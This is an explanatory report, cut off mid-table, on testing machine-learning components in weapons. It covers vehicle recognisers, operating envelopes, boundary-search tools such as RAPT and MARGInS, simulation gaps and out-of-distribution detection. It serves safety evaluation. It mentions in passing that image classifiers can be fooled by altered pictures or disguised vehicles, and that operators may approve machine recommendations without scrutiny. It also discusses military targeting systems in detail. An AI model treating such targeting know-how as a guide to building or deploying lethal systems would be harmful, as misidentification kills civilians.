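# Testing machine-learning components before they are used in weapons: deception, run-to-run variation and operating limits

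## What is a machine-learning weapons component, and why do ordinary weapons tests fall short?

A machine-learning component is software that learns its behaviour from data, whereas ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer. In a weapon, it is usually one module among many, such as the software between a drone's camera and its flight controls that detects vehicles in the images. Armed forces have tested airframes, fuzes and guidance computers for decades, but learned modules are newer. Before a force receives a weapon that contains one, testers need to know under what conditions the module stops working, how it behaves when an enemy tries to deceive it, and how much its output varies when the input stays the same.

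In machine learning, developers fit a model to examples instead of writing rules. The model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers run it on examples, compare its answers with the correct ones, and adjust the parameters a little at a time until the answers improve. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters and a language model billions, and individual parameters generally have no clear meaning in terms of the task. A tester therefore cannot look for the number that stands for "tank track". The department treats older, rule-based artificial intelligence as "just software", which can be tested with standard software tests.

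Machine learning is also distinct from autonomy. Autonomy means that people have delegated a task to a machine, and machine learning is one way to build a machine that can do it. Under US Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator. Such a weapon can work without any machine learning, while a weapon that a person steers throughout can use a good deal of it.

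### What the components do

Target recognition is the most familiar use of machine learning in weapons. Katola (2026) reported in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that Ukrainian investigators had found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer module, in the wreckage of a Russian drone, and that the module held readable object-recognition software.

Tracking begins once a target has been detected. The Ukrainian company SkyFall makes an interceptor drone called the P1-SUN Long. According to InternetUA's *Новий український дрон сам знаходить ціль* (2026), the drone's software detects a target at up to one kilometre, depending on the optics, and after lock-on follows it and keeps it in view. SkyFall trains the software on thousands of hours of real flights and simulations, and has built a flying decoy that imitates the heat signature of the Russian Shahed drones the P1-SUN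 Long is built to intercept.

When an enemy jams or fakes satellite signals, a weapon can navigate with a camera and a learned model instead. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, traces camera navigation to the American Tomahawk cruise missile of the 1980s, which compared the ground below it with stored pictures. Engineers wrote that comparison as an explicit calculation rather than training a model to do it.

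Decision support differs from the other components because its output is information for a commander, such as a list of possible targets, so an error does harm only through somebody's decision. The main American case is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon effort to have software analyse drone video. GZERO Media (2026) reported that more than 179 data feeds now flow into the platform. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) recounts that US Central Command used the language model Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury.

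### The component, the weapon, and the weapon with its operator

A test of the component alone covers less than a test of the weapon. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) draws a comparison with aircraft flight controls, which engineers test as a subsystem and then keep evaluating in flight tests of the complete aircraft. For a component, testers mostly record measures of performance, such as the share of vehicles it labels correctly. For the weapon, they want measures of effectiveness, meaning whether it accomplishes the mission. A recogniser with an excellent score may be useless behind a vibrating camera, while one with a poor score may still be useful. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections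 in Somalia were wrong, yet during one live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

Adding the operator again changes what is being tested. Defence writers distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve each recommendation, from a human "on the loop", who watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and from a system that runs with no human oversight. Even a person in the loop may not catch the component's mistakes. One officer in Manson's book described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to GZERO Media, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models joined it and 5,000 afterwards. Spread over 24 hours, 5,000 targets is about one every 17 seconds. The Department of Defense concedes that in missile defence an operator may have too little time to judge at all, or may trust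 the system blindly. Tests therefore need to measure whether the operator catches errors, using real operators working at a realistic pace.

### A vehicle recogniser

From here on, this report uses an invented example. An uncrewed aircraft carries a camera, and a machine-learning recogniser searches each picture for vehicles. It draws a box around each vehicle and gives it a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for vehicles that look more like the armoured vehicles in the training images. The recogniser labels a vehicle "armoured vehicle" if its score is at or above a threshold the developers choose, and "civilian lorry" if it is below.

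Two errors can do serious harm. If a civilian lorry scores above the threshold and nothing later in the chain stops the attack, the aircraft strikes it. If an armoured vehicle scores below the threshold, the aircraft does not attack it and the vehicle drives on to fight. Raising the threshold makes the first error less likely and the second more likely, so no setting removes both unless the scores separate the two kinds of vehicle perfectly.

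How often a recogniser's "armoured" labels are wrong depends on the traffic as well as the software. Suppose it labels 2 per cent of lorries as armoured and misses 5 per cent of armoured vehicles. On a road with 100 of each, it produces 95 correct "armoured" labels and 2 false ones. On a road with 100 armoured vehicles and 10,000 lorries, the same software produces 95 correct labels and 200 false ones, so about two in three of its "armoured" labels are wrong. A single accuracy figure from a balanced test would not show this.

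### Data sets and test stages

Developers normally divide their labelled pictures into three sets. They fit the model's parameters to the training set, then use the validation set to choose among versions of the model and fix settings such as the threshold. (Engineers also use "validation" more broadly, to mean confirming that a product meets its users' needs.) They don't use the test set until those choices are final. They need this third set because a team that tries forty versions and keeps the one with the best validation score has partly selected for luck, so that score overstates the model's performance.

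Even a locked test set can mislead if developers divided the data carelessly. In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, a Sandia National Laboratories paper, Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023) want reviewers to check how developers divided their data by time and place. In drone video, for example, neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A random split puts near-copies in both the training and test sets, which inflates the model's score because it has effectively been trained on the test images. Labels can also be faulty. Manson told The Wire China that Project Maven first used volunteers from the armed services to label images. Their work was inconsistent, and some became so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the pictures.

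The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force, describes two stages of military testing. Developmental testing checks a system against its technical specifications and contract while engineers are still building it. Operational testing checks whether representative users can accomplish a mission with the system in conditions as close as possible to combat. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to the designers, and one that passes moves to operational testing. After that, it either returns to developmental testing or is fielded, meaning released to forces for use. For the vehicle recogniser, developmental testing would include scoring it on the locked pictures and flying it over parked vehicles on a range. In operational testing, an ordinary crew would fly it against a moving, mixed convoy whose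 drivers do not want to be found.

The National Academies committee concluded that this process, with its clearly separated stages, had worked well for most Air Force weapons over 70 years but fails for artificial intelligence because it was never designed for such systems. The committee also said that fielded models are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data.

### Reading between the test points

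No force tries out a weapon at every speed, height and temperature it will meet. Testers sample some conditions and infer the rest. Take an unguided bomb. Engineers drop it at release speeds of 150 and 250 metres per second, measure how far forward it travels, and draw a straight line between the two results to predict the distance at speeds in between. The error of that line has a ceiling. For a smooth function f on an interval of width h, the error is at most

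h²/8 × the largest value of |f″| on the interval,

where f″ expresses how sharply the curve bends. The equations of drag limit the bending. If they cap it at 0.02 metres per (m/s)², an illustrative figure, the line is wrong by at most 100²/8 × 0.02 = 25 metres at every speed that nobody tested. The two drops alone would never justify that statement. Physics supplies the cap.

Conventional weapons have abrupt changes too, for instance in airflow near the speed of sound. But engineers can use theory to predict roughly where these changes will occur, and they add test points there.

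Nobody has a comparable cap for a recogniser. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its guidebook on autonomous systems that learned components may have no underlying physics model that can predict their outputs consistently. It is also unclear what it means for a picture to lie "between" two tested ones. A colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 numbers, and a snowy road does not lie halfway along any line from one tested picture to another. Outside the camera, twelve factors such as light, haze, season and camera angle, with six settings each, make about 2.2 billion combinations. The department's own estimate for autonomous systems ranges from billions to trillions.

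Ordinary tests also rely on written specifications. When a programmer turns a requirement into code, a tester can trace one to the other and aim tests at the points where the code branches. The recogniser instead identifies armoured vehicles by whatever pattern happened to separate them from lorries in its training pictures. The Department of Defense gives the hypothetical example of a road vehicle that brakes for a certain shade of red, whatever its shape, because red went with stop signs in training. Such a component would pass every test that used real stop signs. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, add that testers often lack a "test oracle", a reliable source of the right answer. Testers know which vehicles they parked under the trees on a range, but they may not know what is in pictures from a war.

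Traditional acquisition also assumes that a system stays the same after delivery and needs no more testing. SkyFall, however, can remotely update the neural network in its interceptors while they are in service. Each retraining produces a somewhat different function, so a test of the old one is only indirect evidence about the new one.

Testers can still infer something from test results. Most small changes to a picture do not change the label a recogniser assigns, and a recogniser that has done well on hundreds of vehicles under an overcast sky will probably do well on the next overcast day at the same site. This inference is statistical and holds only to the extent that new inputs resemble the tested ones. Repeating a test under one condition measures the variability under that condition but provides little information about other conditions.

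### Snow, deception and repetition

Where the component stops working, whether an enemy can deceive it, and how much its results vary from run to run are separate questions. A good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

Project Maven illustrates why operating limits matter. Its algorithms had become good enough over desert, Manson told The Wire China, but in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background largely green, accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower. In Ukraine they could not recognise tanks, tell a tank with its turret blown off from an intact one, or recognise objects in snow. Detection scores of 10 to 30 per cent began to recover only after the team had gathered new satellite images and the vendors had retrained the algorithms, which took time. Such failures can occur without any randomness. With its parameters frozen and its computer unchanged,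 the vehicle recogniser could give a lorry in snow the same wrong score every time and still pass a repeatability test.

Adding winter pictures to the training set might help the recogniser cope with snow but still leave it open to deception. Chandrasekaran and colleagues recall that Szegedy and colleagues showed that a picture can be deliberately altered so that an image classifier gets it wrong, even though people cannot tell it from an ordinary one. An enemy looks for such weaknesses. Many correct labels on vehicles in real snow, whose crews were not trying to fool the recogniser, are therefore poor evidence of how it will label a lorry that somebody has painted, draped or parked to deceive it.

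A machine-learning component's output can vary between runs even in good conditions with no enemy interference. Language models commonly choose each word by a weighted random draw, so an analyst who asks a model twice to rank possible targets from the same intelligence reports may get two different rankings. Each ranking could look sensible by itself, and an evaluator who ran every case only once would not discover the variation.

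## How are the conditions in which a component works mapped?

Testers map a component's limits by varying its operating conditions and recording where its performance drops below what its users need. They use the results to declare an operating envelope, the set of conditions in which they have shown that the component meets its requirements. Pilots have long flown within envelopes defined by speed, height and load. The conditions that define a recogniser's envelope are less obvious, so testers must first choose which ones to vary.

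### From a list of factors to a declared limit

The test team for the vehicle recogniser works with image analysts, aircrew and the developers to list the factors that could change how a vehicle looks in the picture. It then gives each factor a range and divides the range into levels. A short list might have seven factors.

| Factor | Levels | Number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Light | high sun, low sun, overcast, twilight | 4 |
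| Motion | parked, moving | 2 |
| Air | clear, haze, rain, falling snow, dust | 5 |
| Ground | sand, grass, trees, buildings, lying snow | 5 |
| Side of the vehicle facing the camera | eight directions | 8 |
| Aircraft height | low, medium, high | 3 |
| Share of the vehicle hidden | none, under half, over half | 3 |

The range of each factor should be based on where the force expects to fight, not on the pictures the developers already have. Next, the team sorts its existing pictures by the levels of each factor and looks for gaps. A collection of 50,000 pictures can easily contain none of a moving lorry at twilight on snow. The team fills the gaps by collecting the missing pictures on flights or simulating them, scores the recogniser in each condition, and looks for the factors that lower its scores.

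Suppose haze matters most, and the requirement is to label 90 per cent of armoured vehicles correctly. The recogniser labels 96 per cent correctly when visibility is 10 kilometres, 92 per cent at 4 kilometres and 84 per cent at 3. A straight line between the last two results crosses 90 per cent at 3.75 kilometres. Declaring that figure as the limit would be rash, because the weather forecast may be wrong by a kilometre and each percentage rests on a limited number of trials. The team might therefore declare 5 kilometres. On days with visibility between 3.75 and 5 kilometres, the crew would then have to do without a recogniser that would probably have worked.

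Factors also interact. The recogniser may work in 3 kilometres of visibility from low height but need 6 from high up. If the team states one limit per factor, it has to require 6 kilometres at every height. A joint limit, with different visibilities for different heights, lets the component be used in more of the conditions where it works, but it takes more tests to establish and is harder for a crew to remember.

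### Operational design domains

Makers of self-driving cars do similar work using the term "operational design domain". SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines this as the conditions in which a driving feature is designed to function, such as types of road, places, weather and times of day. One feature might be meant only for dry motorways in daylight. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies the term to the machine-learning component and uses "operational domain" for the system around it. A component's domain can therefore include things that pilots would not consider flying conditions, such as image contrast.

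A design domain is the set of conditions in which engineers intended a component to work. The operating envelope includes only the conditions in which tests have confirmed that it works, so it may be much smaller. Testers still have to test the conditions that are in the design domain but outside the envelope.

The civil idea applies only partly to weapons. A taxi company can choose its city, keep its cars in the garage in fog, and program a car to pull over if conditions worsen on the way, but an army has to go where the enemy is. The enemy also has good reason to move in whatever weather the recogniser handles worst. A force therefore needs to teach its crews the recogniser's operating limits while keeping those limits secret from everyone else, whereas a car maker can print them in the owner's manual.

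### Covering the combinations

The seven factors in the table give 4 × 2 × 5 × 5 × 8 × 3 × 3 = 14,400 combinations. A team that flew ten of them a day would need almost four years to try each one once.

Combinatorial coverage requires fewer tests than trying every full combination. Testers make sure that every pair of levels, such as haze with trees or low sun with a moving vehicle, occurs together in at least one test. The method comes from software testing, where most faults depend on only a few settings at once. The table contains 374 such pairs, and a single test covers 21 of them, because seven factors form 21 pairs. At least 40 tests are necessary, because the eight viewing directions and five kinds of air form 40 pairs and each test can contain only one of those. Covering all 2,516 triples of levels takes at least 8 × 5 × 5 = 200 tests. An actual test plan may need somewhat more than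 these minimums.

A team can apply the same count to pictures it already has. If a test set contains 355 of the 374 pairs, its pairwise coverage is 95 per cent. The list of the 19 missing pairs is more useful than the percentage because it would show, for example, whether all 19 involve snow.

A test plan with full coverage can still miss failures. Forty tests are about 0.3 per cent of all the combinations. Viewing direction, air and ground can combine in 200 ways, and a 40-test plan can include at most 40 of them. If the recogniser fails only when it sees a vehicle from behind, in haze, against trees, the plan has at least a four in five chance of missing the problem, unless the planners suspected it.

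Even a condition included in the plan gets very little testing. A recogniser that mislabels 30 per cent of lorries on snow in low sun has a 70 per cent chance of passing a single test in those conditions. The levels are also coarse, so "haze" might mean visibility of one kilometre or of eight. Two pictures in the same box of the table may get different labels, because such components can be sensitive to small changes in input. The Department of Defense lists this sensitivity among the reasons evaluators cannot readily generalise from particular tests.

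Combinatorial coverage is best used to find combinations of conditions that have not been tested, and it is a poor basis for estimating how often the component will be right.

### Searching for the edge

Coverage spreads tests across the conditions without regard to the results. Boundary search uses each result to decide where to test next, and concentrates tests on the conditions where the component's output changes fastest.

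When only one factor varies, a tester can find the operating limit by repeated halving. Suppose the recogniser's score for a certain vehicle is above the threshold when visibility is 10 kilometres and below it when visibility is zero. If the score changes continuously, it must cross the threshold somewhere in between. The tester tries 5 kilometres, keeps the half that contains the crossing, and repeats the process. Seven tests narrow the crossing down to 78 metres, while an evenly spaced grid would need 127 for the same precision. *Epsilon-Neighborhood Decision-Boundary Governed Estimation (EDGE) of 2D Black Box Classifier Functions* (2025) builds on this principle for two factors. In trials on three mathematical functions and a problem in the stability of an electricity grid, the algorithm needed fewer evaluations than grid searches or other adaptive methods, and traced the boundary better.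 Halving is only guaranteed to find one crossing, however, and the recogniser might also fail in a narrow band around 7 kilometres that the search never visits.

Military testers have mostly used a broader search, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) explains how it works. A test engineer chooses the factors to vary and the scores that define success, and a simulator runs a first batch of scenarios. RAPT fits a statistical model to the results to predict the score at untried settings and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then picks new scenarios where the predicted score changes steeply and the uncertainty is high. It uses both criteria because steepness alone would keep the search near the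 first sharp change it found, while uncertainty alone would spread the runs evenly. After the last run, RAPT groups the scenarios by outcome and identifies pairs with similar settings but different outcomes, which are candidates for expensive live tests.

The team tested RAPT's search on artificial mathematical surfaces whose cliffs they had already located. The search covered nearly the whole boundary in under half the runs that an evenly spread sample needed. Going from two inputs to three greatly increased the number of runs, and Mullins and colleagues concede that this number still grows exponentially as inputs are added. Labelling which samples lay near the boundary afterwards was less reliable. On a surface that mixed slopes, cliffs and noise, one method flagged 86 per cent of the samples near a boundary, but half of the samples it flagged were not near one. With a second method, 76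 per cent of the flagged samples were near a boundary, but it missed 42 per cent of the samples that were.

They also ran the search on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to reach a point and return before its battery ran out. The six factors were the two coordinates of each of three obstacles. The vehicle's planner was a hand-written route-finding rule, made deliberately naive so that the search would have boundaries to find. It contained no machine learning, and six coordinates are a far simpler input than a picture. Still, the laboratory installed the tool at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Keyport, and according to *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, the dissertation behind the tool, naval testers have used it to identify what in the environment triggers faults in underwater vehicles' safety behaviour.

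Random variation makes the search harder. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, generated 40,000 simulated scenarios from five factors and ran each one ten times, with ocean currents and navigation drift. In one scenario the vehicle succeeded completely on the first run, stayed safe but failed its mission on the second, and completed the mission but broke a safety rule on the third. The boundary between outcomes is then a blurred zone. A run at its centre is as likely to give the wrong outcome as the right one, and the wrong outcome becomes less likely farther from the centre. In tests on artificial functions, the adaptive search lost its advantage as the zone widened, until it was only spreading samples evenly.

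They then searched on continuous measurements, such as the vehicle's distance from its waypoint, instead of on pass or fail. The boundaries they found stayed in the same place even when drift was so bad that the vehicle always missed its target. For the recogniser, the equivalent would be to search on its score between 0 and 1 instead of its label. But a stable boundary in the score shows where the component's behaviour changes, and a commander needs to know where the mission succeeds. In the underwater simulation, the boundaries found under severe drift did not separate success from failure, because every run failed.

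Wisnowski, Karl and Ahner thought RAPT too specialised for smaller test teams and built an alternative, BEAST (Boundary Exploration through Adaptive Sampling Techniques), as an add-in for the commercial statistics package JMP. For pass-or-fail results, it compares each completed test with its five nearest neighbours. If all five have the same result as that test, the tool treats the area as uninteresting. One disagreement marks a possible boundary, and two or more mark a probable one. BEAST then proposes new tests halfway between neighbours that disagree, adds some random scatter around them, and repeats the process once the new results are in. In demonstrations on invented surfaces, the new points clustered where the result changed sharply, but the team gave no measured comparison with other methods. By default, the tool drops any factor that accounts for less than 5 per cent of the variation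 in a result, so it could drop a factor that causes problems only in a small part of the range of conditions.

The third tool, NASA's MARGInS (Model-based Analysis of Realizable Goals in Systems), has handled the largest problems. Davies, Pressburger and colleagues (2014), in *MARGInS*, describe its use on the launch abort system of the Orion spacecraft, with between 10,000 and 100,000 simulated runs over hundreds of variables. The tool sorts the runs into classes such as safe and unsafe, looks for rules that separate the classes, and proposes further runs near the dividing lines. They also compared a related method, which generated tests from a learned approximation of an aircraft's aerodynamics, with "N-factor" tests. After 25 tests, the two methods had covered similar shares of their items, with 21 of 33 (64 per cent) for the learned method and 16 of 26 (62 per cent) for the N-factor tests.

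Later work, reported in *MARGInS*, applied the tool to a neural network that imitates the motion of a Boeing 747. The tool searched for conditions in which the network strays too far from a detailed simulator. It outlined the region of acceptable agreement more clearly than random sampling did, although the paper supports this with pictures, not error rates. The network's inputs were also physical quantities that engineers can vary one at a time.

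Related research looks for failures without mapping the whole boundary. With US Navy funding, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026) searched for failures in simulations of a car whose neural-network controller had to avoid obstacles. Their method, described in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, performed better than the alternatives they tried. A failure found this way is solid evidence against the controller in that simulator. The tester learns much less from finding none, because a better search might have found one.

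### The gap between simulation and reality

All three tools need a simulator, because nobody can fly the thousands of sorties needed to map where a component stops working. The Department of Defense recommends the tools provided the models and simulations are "sufficiently representative", and suggests using the results to choose where to test in the real world.

That condition is hard to meet for a camera. A simulator that computes an underwater vehicle's path has to get currents, fuel and sonar range about right, but a simulator that renders pictures for a recogniser has to reproduce whatever the recogniser relies on, and nobody fully knows what that is. The rendered snow may be too clean, or lack the grain that a cold sensor adds, and the operating limits found in simulation will then differ from those found on the test range.

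Leaving one detail out of a simulation can greatly change the mapped boundaries. Earlier work with RAPT used a simulation without random effects, and the boundaries were sharp lines. When Mullins and colleagues added navigation drift in the underwater experiments, the lines broadened and scattered, and with enough drift the tool classified the entire test space as boundary.

Boundary search is also especially vulnerable to simulator faults, because it looks for abrupt changes, which can come from a bug in the simulator as well as from real conditions such as weather. The NASA team encountered this problem on Orion, where Davies and colleagues report that an unexpected thrust instability came from a mixture of physics and problems in the model. Finding such a fault helps whoever maintains the simulator, but the map is not fit for setting limits until someone has separated the real abrupt changes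 from those caused by the simulator.

Testers can measure the gap between simulated and real results by running the recogniser on the same scenes in both. Suppose a team films 100 arrangements of vehicles on a range and renders the same 100 in the simulator, and the recogniser gets 80 right in each. The averages match, but if the 20 scenes it got wrong on film are all different from the 20 it got wrong in the simulator, the simulator mispredicted the result for 40 of the 100 scenes, and a boundary drawn from it would be almost useless. Testers therefore have to compare results scene by scene and include scenes near the supposed boundary. Even then, the comparison supports using the simulator only for the kinds of scene compared.

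### Factors nobody listed

The table of seven factors leaves out dirt on the lens, smoke from burning vehicles and picture compression when the radio link is poor. It also leaves out battle damage, such as the missing turrets that defeated Project Maven's algorithms in Ukraine. Few people would have listed missing turrets before the war there. A coverage figure can't reveal such omissions, because testers calculate it from the factors on the list.

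The Department of Defense suggests automatic domain randomisation, in which software keeps varying the simulated conditions and produces scenarios that a human planner might overlook. This helps find unusual combinations of known factors, but it cannot vary a factor that the simulator does not contain. A team is more likely to discover such factors by keeping all the pictures from one real site out of training and then testing on that site. If performance drops there although every listed factor matches the other sites, something is missing from the list. The team still has to identify the missing factor, usually by examining the failures one at a time.

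The best-known published figures on the limits of a military recogniser concern snow, which was already a known factor. In 2024 Bloomberg published recognition rates for Maven. According to a summary on the news platform Nordot, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, and Maven's rate fell to 30 per cent in snow. These figures are consistent with Manson's account of the algorithms' trouble in Ukraine, but Manson reports for Bloomberg, so the two sources are hardly independent.

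The figures are clear enough as a warning but would be nearly useless as part of an envelope. They don't include a false-alarm rate, so a score of 60 per cent could come from a cautious recogniser or from one that labels most objects as tanks. It is also unclear whether "snow" meant snow in the air, which hides the vehicle, or snow on the ground, which changes the background. The table above treats these as separate factors because they could require different limits and different new training data.

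The figures are now two years old, and the programme has grown a great deal since. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 account from a Washington research institute, reports that the platform helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, and estimates that it has roughly 80,000 users. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October 2026. CSIS describes great improvement, but it measures speed, staffing and use, and gives no recognition rate for any kind of weather. Target recognition is one of many feeds into the platform, so the platform could improve without the recogniser improving. The 30 per cent figure is therefore not a sound measure of Maven's performance in snow today, and the public evidence contains no newer one.

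### What a commander would need

A commander deciding whether to launch needs limits that the crew can check beforehand, such as forecast visibility, height and type of ground. The commander also needs to know how often, within those limits, the component misses armoured vehicles and how often it mistakes lorries for them. Performance just outside the limits matters too, because a crew might accept a small excursion in an emergency if performance declines gradually, but should not if it drops sharply. Since conditions change during a flight, a person or a system has to detect when the aircraft leaves the limits, which is the subject of the next section.

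For a simulated vehicle with a handful of numerical factors, the methods available in 2025 and 2026 can do much of this. They find the edge of the working conditions with far fewer runs than evenly spaced tests would need, and they show how sharply performance drops there. There is much less published evidence for camera-based recognisers. A team can set a defensible limit on a factor that it can measure and vary, such as haze or height, while keeping the other factors within tested levels. Across all seven factors at once, it can report only the conditions it has tested, with error rates for some of them and large untested gaps between them.

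Users have sometimes had to find out for themselves where a component works. According to Lawfare's review of Manson's book, special operators in Somalia found Maven's first algorithms useless and disconnected them. Later, with a contractor's help, they discovered that the software could sometimes help them detect people and vehicles. Learning the limits by experience was tolerable there because people were watching the same video. An uncrewed aircraft that acts on its own labels leaves little room for this kind of learning. The people operating it would have to stay within the conditions that testers have already covered, and accept that on many days the weather, the ground or the enemy will put the target outside those conditions.

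## Can a component recognise an input unlike those it learned from?

The crew of the uncrewed aircraft can check height and forecast visibility before relying on the vehicle recogniser. But the forecast may be wrong, and the crew can't check a factor that is missing from the list. Engineers therefore try to build a warning into the component. An out-of-distribution input differs in a relevant way from the data developers used to train and test the component. An out-of-distribution detector is software added to score how unfamiliar each input is and to flag or reject those beyond a threshold.

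### Fog, excavators and traffic

The recogniser has two labels, "armoured vehicle" and "civilian lorry". If it was trained on pictures taken in clear air and is then shown a familiar type of armoured vehicle in fog, the conditions have changed but one of the labels is still correct. Researchers call this covariate shift. If it is shown a tracked excavator, and the training pictures contained none, neither label is correct. This is called semantic shift. Ideally, the recogniser would still label vehicles in light fog but give the excavator no label.

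The mix of inputs can also change while each input stays familiar, as on the road with 10,000 lorries described earlier. A detector that examines one picture at a time then finds nothing unusual. Other changes are too slow to notice from one day to the next. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the Air Force study described earlier, gives the examples of dirt building up on a sensor and landscapes changing in satellite pictures. It adds that even an update to a sensor's software can shift the data. The committee judged that models cannot robustly detect out-of-distribution data.

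### Confident and wrong

Relying on a recogniser's own confidence, the simplest warning of an unfamiliar input, is unsafe, as a US Air Force test shows. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports an account of the test by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official. An experimental target recogniser first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The team then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the recogniser was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but confident that it was right 90 per cent of the time. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

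The story dates from December 2021, when the Air & Space Forces Magazine news digest *Ukraine defense* (2021) linked to it. It is based on Simpson's spoken remarks, and neither the data nor the number of pictures has been published. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can attribute the whole drop to the angle. A 2026 article in Air Force Times describes the 25 per cent figure as a result "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test.

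The arithmetic inside a recogniser explains how this can happen. Its last layer produces one raw number, called a logit, for each label. A formula called softmax turns the logits f₁, f₂ and so on into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

These probabilities add up to 1 across the developers' labels, so none can be assigned to "neither". Suppose a familiar armoured vehicle produces logits of 12 for "armoured" and 8 for "lorry", while the excavator produces 2 and −2. Softmax depends only on the gap between the logits, which is 4 in both cases, so the recogniser reports 98 per cent confidence in "armoured" both times. Training adjusted the recogniser to separate armoured vehicles from lorries, but did nothing to lower its confidence on objects that are neither.

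### Four ways to score unfamiliarity

**Maximum softmax probability** is the largest pₖ. The detector flags an input when this value is low. This method takes almost no computation and is the standard baseline, but it would miss the excavator above.

**Energy** uses the size of the logits as well as the gaps between them:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ)

Higher energy means a less familiar input. The armoured vehicle in the example has an energy of −12.02 and the excavator −2.02, so a threshold between them would flag the excavator as unfamiliar. The score works only if unfamiliar objects tend to produce small logits, but some produce large ones.

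**Mahalanobis distance** uses the network's features, the list of numbers z from which the last layer calculates the logits. For each class c, developers compute the average feature list μ_c over the training pictures, and a matrix Σ that describes how the features spread around those averages. The score is the distance to the nearest class average, measured in units of that spread:

M(x) = min over c of √[(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)]

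If one feature typically varies by 1 and a second, independent feature by 10, a picture 5 units from the class average on the first feature has a distance of 5, while a picture 5 units from it on the second has a distance of only 0.5. Lee and Kim (2024) explain in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* that the method assumes each class forms a bell-shaped cloud.

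**Nearest-neighbour distance** drops that assumption. The software scales every feature list to length 1, written ẑ, and measures how far the new picture is from the k-th closest training picture:

Dₖ(x) = ‖ẑ − ẑ₍ₖ₎‖

The drawback is that the aircraft must store the features of the training pictures and search through them for every frame. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of detectors, found that some methods took orders of magnitude longer than others, which is a serious problem for a small computer on a drone.

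Developers can set the threshold for any of these scores without using unfamiliar pictures. They choose the value that accepts, say, 95 per cent of the familiar pictures they kept out of training.

### Reading the performance figures

The most common summary of a detector's performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as less familiar than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. A detector that guesses gets 50 per cent, and one that separates the two groups perfectly gets 100 per cent.

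The false-positive rate at 95 per cent acceptance describes one threshold instead of all of them. Testers set the detector to accept 95 per cent of familiar inputs and count the share of unfamiliar ones that it also accepts. Lower is better. (Zhang and colleagues count unfamiliar inputs as the positives, which reverses the measure: the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar ones. Figures with the same name from different papers may therefore not be comparable.)

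A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless at the usual threshold, which is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar pictures. If a detector ranks 10 per cent of unfamiliar pictures as more familiar than any familiar one, and gets every other comparison right, its AUROC is 90 per cent and it accepts 10 per cent of unfamiliar pictures at that threshold. If another detector ranks 10 per cent of familiar pictures below all the unfamiliar ones, and also gets the rest right, its AUROC is 90 per cent too, but it accepts every unfamiliar picture at the same threshold.

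Neither measure accounts for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose the vehicle recogniser processes 10,000 frames, 100 of them unfamiliar, and its detector accepts 95 per cent of the familiar frames and 30 per cent of the unfamiliar ones.

| | Accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 familiar frames | 9,405 | 495 |
| 100 unfamiliar frames | 30 | 70 |

The detector raises 565 alarms, of which 70 (about 12 per cent) are correct. At one frame a second, false alarms come about three times a minute for nearly three hours, and a crew would soon learn to ignore the alarms. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to accept 99.3 per cent of familiar frames while still catching 70 of the unfamiliar ones, but a threshold that accepts that many familiar frames normally catches fewer unfamiliar ones.

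### Results on everyday photographs

Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods, many of them on classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used 45,000 test images from those categories and five sets of images from outside them. They divided the five sets into harder and easier groups, based on how well detectors had performed on them. For ResNet-50, a widely used network, the four scores gave these AUROCs.

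| Score | Harder sets (%) | Easier sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 75.9 | 89.5 |
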